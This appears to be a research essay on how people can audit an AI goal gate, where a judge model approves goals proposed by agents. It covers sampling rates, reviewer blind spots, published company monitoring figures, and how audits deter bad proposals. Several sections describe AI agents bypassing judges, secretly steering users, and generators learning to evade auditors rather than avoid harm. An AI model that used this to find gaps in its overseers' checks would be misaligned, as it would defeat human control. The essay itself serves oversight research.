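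Passing such an audit means little if the search was weak. In simulations, auditors with a fixed plan often passed systems that had a serious weakness. A targeted search also does not estimate the average rate of bad approvals, so it cannot replace the random checks.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when the lowest plausible value of a system's average risk since deployment exceeds the highest plausible value of its original risk by a set margin. This suits a gate whose normal error rate is known, but the alarm will respond slowly to a late failure because it averages over the whole period. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered inference assumes a fixed plan for sampling the cases people label, although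 some recent versions use earlier results to choose the next cases.

### What a sample of approvals leaves out

Even if people checked every approval, they would learn nothing about the harmless goals the judge rejected. In the running example, the judge rejects only 123 proposals a week, and people could read them all in about four hours. They would find that 40 of the rejected goals were harmless and 83 were bad.

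Auditors also need those 83 to measure the judge. The share of approved goals that are bad could fall either because the judge has improved or because the generator is proposing fewer bad goals. An auditor who knows that the judge rejected 83 bad goals and approved 17 can calculate its false-approval rate as 17%. In practice, the 17 would be an estimate from the audit sample, so the rate would be uncertain too.

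In Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode, more than a third of the unsafe actions bypassed the judge. An agent might similarly pursue a goal that it never wrote down as a proposal. To check for such goals, auditors could draw a random sample of actions from the agents' logs and match each one to an approved goal. The rule of three applies here too, so if all 300 actions in a sample matched, that would suggest that at most about 1% of the logged actions had no approved goal.

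Training might also lead the generator to stop proposing a whole class of useful goals, as Yue and Vance's results suggest. Those goals would appear in neither the approvals nor the rejections, so to notice the loss, developers would have to compare the generator's current proposals with those it made before training.

Some harm comes only from a combination of approved goals. One goal might copy customer records into a shared folder, and another might open that folder to outside partners. Each could look reasonable alone. A random sample of 300 from 9,877 approvals would have less than a one in a thousand chance of including both goals, and the auditor would still have to notice the connection.

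Auditors could instead pick a folder, an account or a customer at random and read every goal approved that week that affects it. If they still read about 3% of all approvals, they would have roughly a 3% chance of seeing both goals, and would see them together. They should group goals by what they affect rather than by which agent proposed them, because the two goals may come from different agents.

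## Whether auditing a sample gives people back control

An audit gives people control over a gate only if it lets them learn how often the gate errs, notice when that rate changes, stop a bad goal before it does serious harm, and correct whatever let the goal through. In the running example, the gate approves 9,877 goals, 17 of them bad, and people spend ten hours a week reading 300 of the approved goals, chosen at random.

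This audit does moderately well on the first two tests, since it quickly reveals a broken gate but can't precisely measure a low rate of bad approvals. It does badly on the third, because people read only 3% of approvals and an agent may have finished its work before anyone reads the goal. It passes the fourth only if someone is required to act on the findings. Its performance on all four tests depends on how well auditors recognise a bad goal.

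### What companies publish

People at AI companies review far less than 3% of what agents do. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate the share from the companies' own figures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of its internal agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Because the monitors flag one or two records per thousand, people read about one in every one to two million of all records. Those 50 come from the flagged records, so reading them can't show how often the monitors miss something.

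According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI tracks how often Auto-review approves and rejects requests, how long it takes and how often users overrule it. These figures could stay steady while the judge approved more dangerous actions, if users did not notice. OpenAI tells users that Codex keeps transcripts of past reviews, and suggests asking Codex to analyse them before changing the rules. A company could have people read a random sample of such transcripts, but no company appears to publish such an audit.

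The nearest equivalent to auditing a sample is outside testing. METR, an independent evaluator, lists several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. One of its staff also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Such testing is a good way to find weaknesses, but it does not measure how often the monitors err in ordinary use.

### Looking for something rare

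An auditor in the running example would read about 580 harmless goals for every bad one. People are poor at this kind of search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching images often miss rare targets, and many later experiments have found the same. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It notes that making targets rarer can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more. When targets were rarer, people became more willing to answer that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners did not reliably differ from novices.

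The average effect may be exaggerated, because the smaller studies tended to report larger effects. On the other hand, few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, and bad approvals in the running example are much rarer than that. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, which is a reason to keep auditing sessions short.

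Reading a goal is more like sorting text into categories than searching an image, and rarity can affect the two tasks in opposite ways. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who got no feedback widened a category as examples of it became rarer. Auditors might likewise begin to flag goals they would have passed a month earlier, so the gate would seem to be getting worse when nothing had changed. Having auditors occasionally relabel some goals from earlier audits would reveal this. Auditors may also disagree with one another from the start. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled the risk of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52).

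Studies of people checking AI work have found similar results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) found that people reading long records of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks did not catch. They fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their programs had performed. When they failed, they were still highly confident 79% of the time.

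In 65 of 71 attempts, the participants did something beyond the required check, but only 35 attempts produced evidence of the defect, and in five of those the participant misread it. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Similarly, if a proposal is to delete files because nobody needs them, the auditor has to look for someone who does.

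Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came between the failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, auditors who rarely see a bad goal may be more likely to miss one.

### Giving auditors a better chance

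The testers who blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands did not know they should be looking for danger. Auditors can have a list of what counts as bad, have enough time, and work without seeing the judge's verdict. No published study appears to have tested these three conditions together in audits of goals, but there is some evidence on each.

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved after seeing their first results, which suggests that knowing what can go wrong helps. More time probably helps too. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the difference is time spent repairing the defect, but two minutes may still be too short to check a complicated goal properly. At ten minutes each, 300 checks a week would take 50 hours.

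People who see a wrong verdict can judge less accurately than people who have no help. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games. On cases that the AI had misjudged, people who saw its verdict were right 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for people working alone. Giving people background knowledge along with the verdict raised their accuracy to 27.4%. Skilled people can also do worse with automated help. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool.

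Auditors who receive only approved goals know that the judge approved them all. Mixing in rejected proposals hides the verdict. Adding the week's 123 rejections, 83 of them bad, to the 300 approvals also raises the share of bad goals that auditors see from 0.17% to about 20%.

Planting rejected proposals in the audit sample gives auditors practice only on the kinds of bad goals the judge already recognises. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. Some students also got 50 planted trials that always contained a T, and the program showed them where it was after they answered. These students found more of the rare targets in ordinary trials, without more false alarms. When students had to look for two different letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the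 planted trials. Auditors therefore also need planted cases of the kinds the judge misses, such as false approvals from earlier audits.

Few other remedies work as well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts at a remedy, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. Feedback on every case could make auditors worse, since Caruso and colleagues found that it made people even more inclined to answer that nothing was there. Giving immediate feedback only on planted cases is therefore safer. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards can also reduce the effect of rarity.

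Developers can also use planted cases to estimate the auditors' detection rate, which they need to correct the audit's results. If auditors catch 70 of 100 planted goals, their true detection rate is probably between 60% and 78%. US airports already project images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to test samples whose results the regulator knows. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for AI companies, and say that nobody has published one for the people who review what automated monitors flag. They caution that reviewers may behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results will probably overstate how well they usually perform.

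Developers need to keep measuring the auditors' detection rate because auditors can lose their skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that an audit can then protect less even though its budget stays the same. If the detection rate fell from 70% to 35%, auditors would find half as many bad goals, and the gate would seem to have improved.

### Stopping harm in time

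Even a quick response can take hours. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At Anthropic, human reviews almost always take place within a week. By then, a person can still restore an archived folder but can't recall customer data that an agent has sent to a stranger.

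AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in simulations that a weaker monitor checking an agent's actions before execution was safer than a better one checking them afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people, too, need to supervise agents during their work, because reviewing only the outputs misses errors whose consequences may be serious or irreversible.

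The simplest way to gain time is to delay execution until someone has read the goal, but this stops only the bad goals that people read. The table assumes that auditors recognise 70% of bad goals. It also assumes, as in the earlier example, that signs such as high stakes flag 988 of the approvals, including 12 of the 17 bad ones.

| What people do | Hours a week | Bad goals stopped before the agent acts |
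|---|---|---|
| Read 300 random approvals after the agents have acted | 10 | 0 |
| Hold 300 random approvals until someone has read them | 10 | about 0.4 |
| Hold all 988 marked approvals until a person approves them | 33 | about 8 |

Developers could also hold the whole week's approvals until auditors had read the sample, and release them only if it contained fewer than three bad goals. If the gate had broken down and 2% of approvals were bad, this rule would stop the whole batch, including nearly 200 bad goals, 79% of the time. In an ordinary week it would stop the batch less than 1% of the time, so the usual 17 bad goals would almost always go ahead. Holding batches protects much better against a broken gate than against the few bad goals approved in an ordinary week. It also delays every goal, and shortening the delay would mean auditing a smaller sample.

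For high-stakes goals, human approval is the more direct protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. A goal gate could sort goals in the same way. The class that needs approval has to stay small, because each routine goal in it uses up some of the attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues.

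People may still approve actions they were supposed to stop. In a third group in Yan's study, participants wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. During the simulated day, 148 overreaching actions (60%) went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. A person had approved 133 of the 148. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which an AI agent secretly favoured one option and people chose that option 86% of the time.

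If approvers were no better than Anthropic's testers, holding all the marked goals for approval would stop fewer than two bad goals a week instead of eight. A fixed prohibition may therefore be safer than asking a person about the few kinds of goal that could do the worst damage.

### Whether audits deter bad proposals

Audits could also prevent bad goals that nobody reads, if the generator has something to lose. Economists study this as the *inspection game*. Suppose auditors check a share $a$ of approved proposals and recognise a bad one with probability $d$. The generator gains $G$ from a bad proposal that escapes detection, compared with making a harmless one, and loses $L$ if auditors catch it. A bad proposal does not pay if

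$$(1-ad)\,G - ad\,L < 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad ad > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

With $G = 1$ and $L = 50$, the right-hand side is 1/51, or about 2%. If auditors recognise half of the bad goals, they have to check about 4% of approvals, or 390 a week in the running example. The usual 300 would be enough only if they recognised at least 65% of the bad goals.

Human taxpayers respond to the chance of an audit. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The researchers randomly chose half for a thorough audit. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The letters raised self-reported income, and letters stating a higher chance of an audit raised it more.

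But independent records made a much larger difference. An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put evasion at 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported, and at 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. The two kinds of income differ in other ways, so third-party reporting may not explain the whole gap. Still, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, the researchers concluded that third-party reporting did more than moral reluctance to keep evasion low.

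A log that the generator cannot edit, such as a file server's record of what an agent deleted, could serve the same purpose as an employer's report of wages to a tax authority. A program could compare every log with the approved goal, so auditors would not have to rely on the agent's own account of what it had done. But auditors could not use a log to confirm that nobody needed the files. Some claims, like self-reported income, would still have no independent record to check them against.

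The comparison with taxpayers also fails because a generator has no money to lose. It incurs the loss $L$ only if developers use the auditors' findings in training. With 300 checks and a 70% detection rate, auditors would find only about one bad goal every three weeks. Developers could train another model to recognise similar goals, but the generator might then learn to exploit that model too.

Training may also weaken the effect of a large penalty. GRPO, the training method described earlier, divides scores by their spread within a group of outputs. Suppose the judge rejects seven of eight proposals, which score zero, and approves a bad eighth. If auditors catch the eighth, its advantage is about −2.5 whether the penalty is 1 or 50. If they miss it, its advantage is about +2.5. Auditors would therefore have to catch more than half of such goals to discourage them, rather than 2%. Fewer audits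 would be enough when the judge approves nearly everything, because an undetected bad goal then gains very little over the others. Developers could also leave out the division so that larger penalties have larger effects.

### Learning what auditors miss

A generator that learns from audits may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding harm. Suppose auditors recognise 80% of one kind of bad goal and 5% of another. If they check 4% of approvals, they catch 3.2% of the first kind and 0.2% of the second. If $G$ and $L$ are the same as before and the penalty keeps its full size, this audit rate deters only the first kind. Auditors would have to check 39% of approvals to deter the second.

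The audit could then be misleading. Suppose auditors would recognise 70% of the 17 bad approvals a week, and training replaced these with 34, of which auditors would recognise only 10%. Bad approvals would double, but auditors would find about 70% fewer.

No published study appears to have trained a goal generator on human auditors' findings, so what follows is inferred from how models behaved when trained against language-model judges. Unlike a judge that reads proposals, auditors can wait to see what the agent did, so persuasive wording helps a generator less if they compare the goal with its results. Developers could also use one group of auditors only to measure the gate, keeping that group's findings out of training. If that group's results got worse while the other group's improved, the generator would probably be learning to satisfy the auditors whose findings it was trained on.

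### Whether sampling is enough

Finding a bad goal is useful only if something changes as a result. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors select a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If those people could not, they would have to stop work on it, and on any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to make researchers check more carefully, and cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable did so.

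They have not tested the scheme, but a goal gate could use a similar rule. If auditors found a bad goal, the developers would have to pause every approved goal of the same kind until they had changed and retested the judge. They would also need enough people to respond. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, reviewing them all would take years.

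The argument for sampling is that most approved goals can do little harm, so reading every one would waste people's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates that if a full check takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours, checking saves time only when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In the running example, one approval in 581 is bad and a check takes two minutes. Even with perfect auditors, reading one more approval would save time only if an average bad goal wasted more than 19 hours of work, which is unlikely for goals like sorting files into folders. A sample would still reveal a broken gate, and people could use the time they saved to review the few high-stakes goals.

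The argument against auditing a sample is that it mostly finds harm that has already happened. The gate approves roughly 880 bad goals a year. Auditors who check 300 approvals a week would read about 27 of those and recognise about 19 as bad, usually after the agent had acted. If one bad goal could wipe a hospital's records, learning the gate's error rate would do little to make up for the loss.

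The second argument is stronger wherever a single approved goal can do serious, irreversible harm. Doubling the sample would take another ten hours a week and raise the number of bad goals recognised each year from 19 to about 38 out of 880. Denying the agents permission to delete records permanently would take no auditing time and protect the records even from goals that nobody read.
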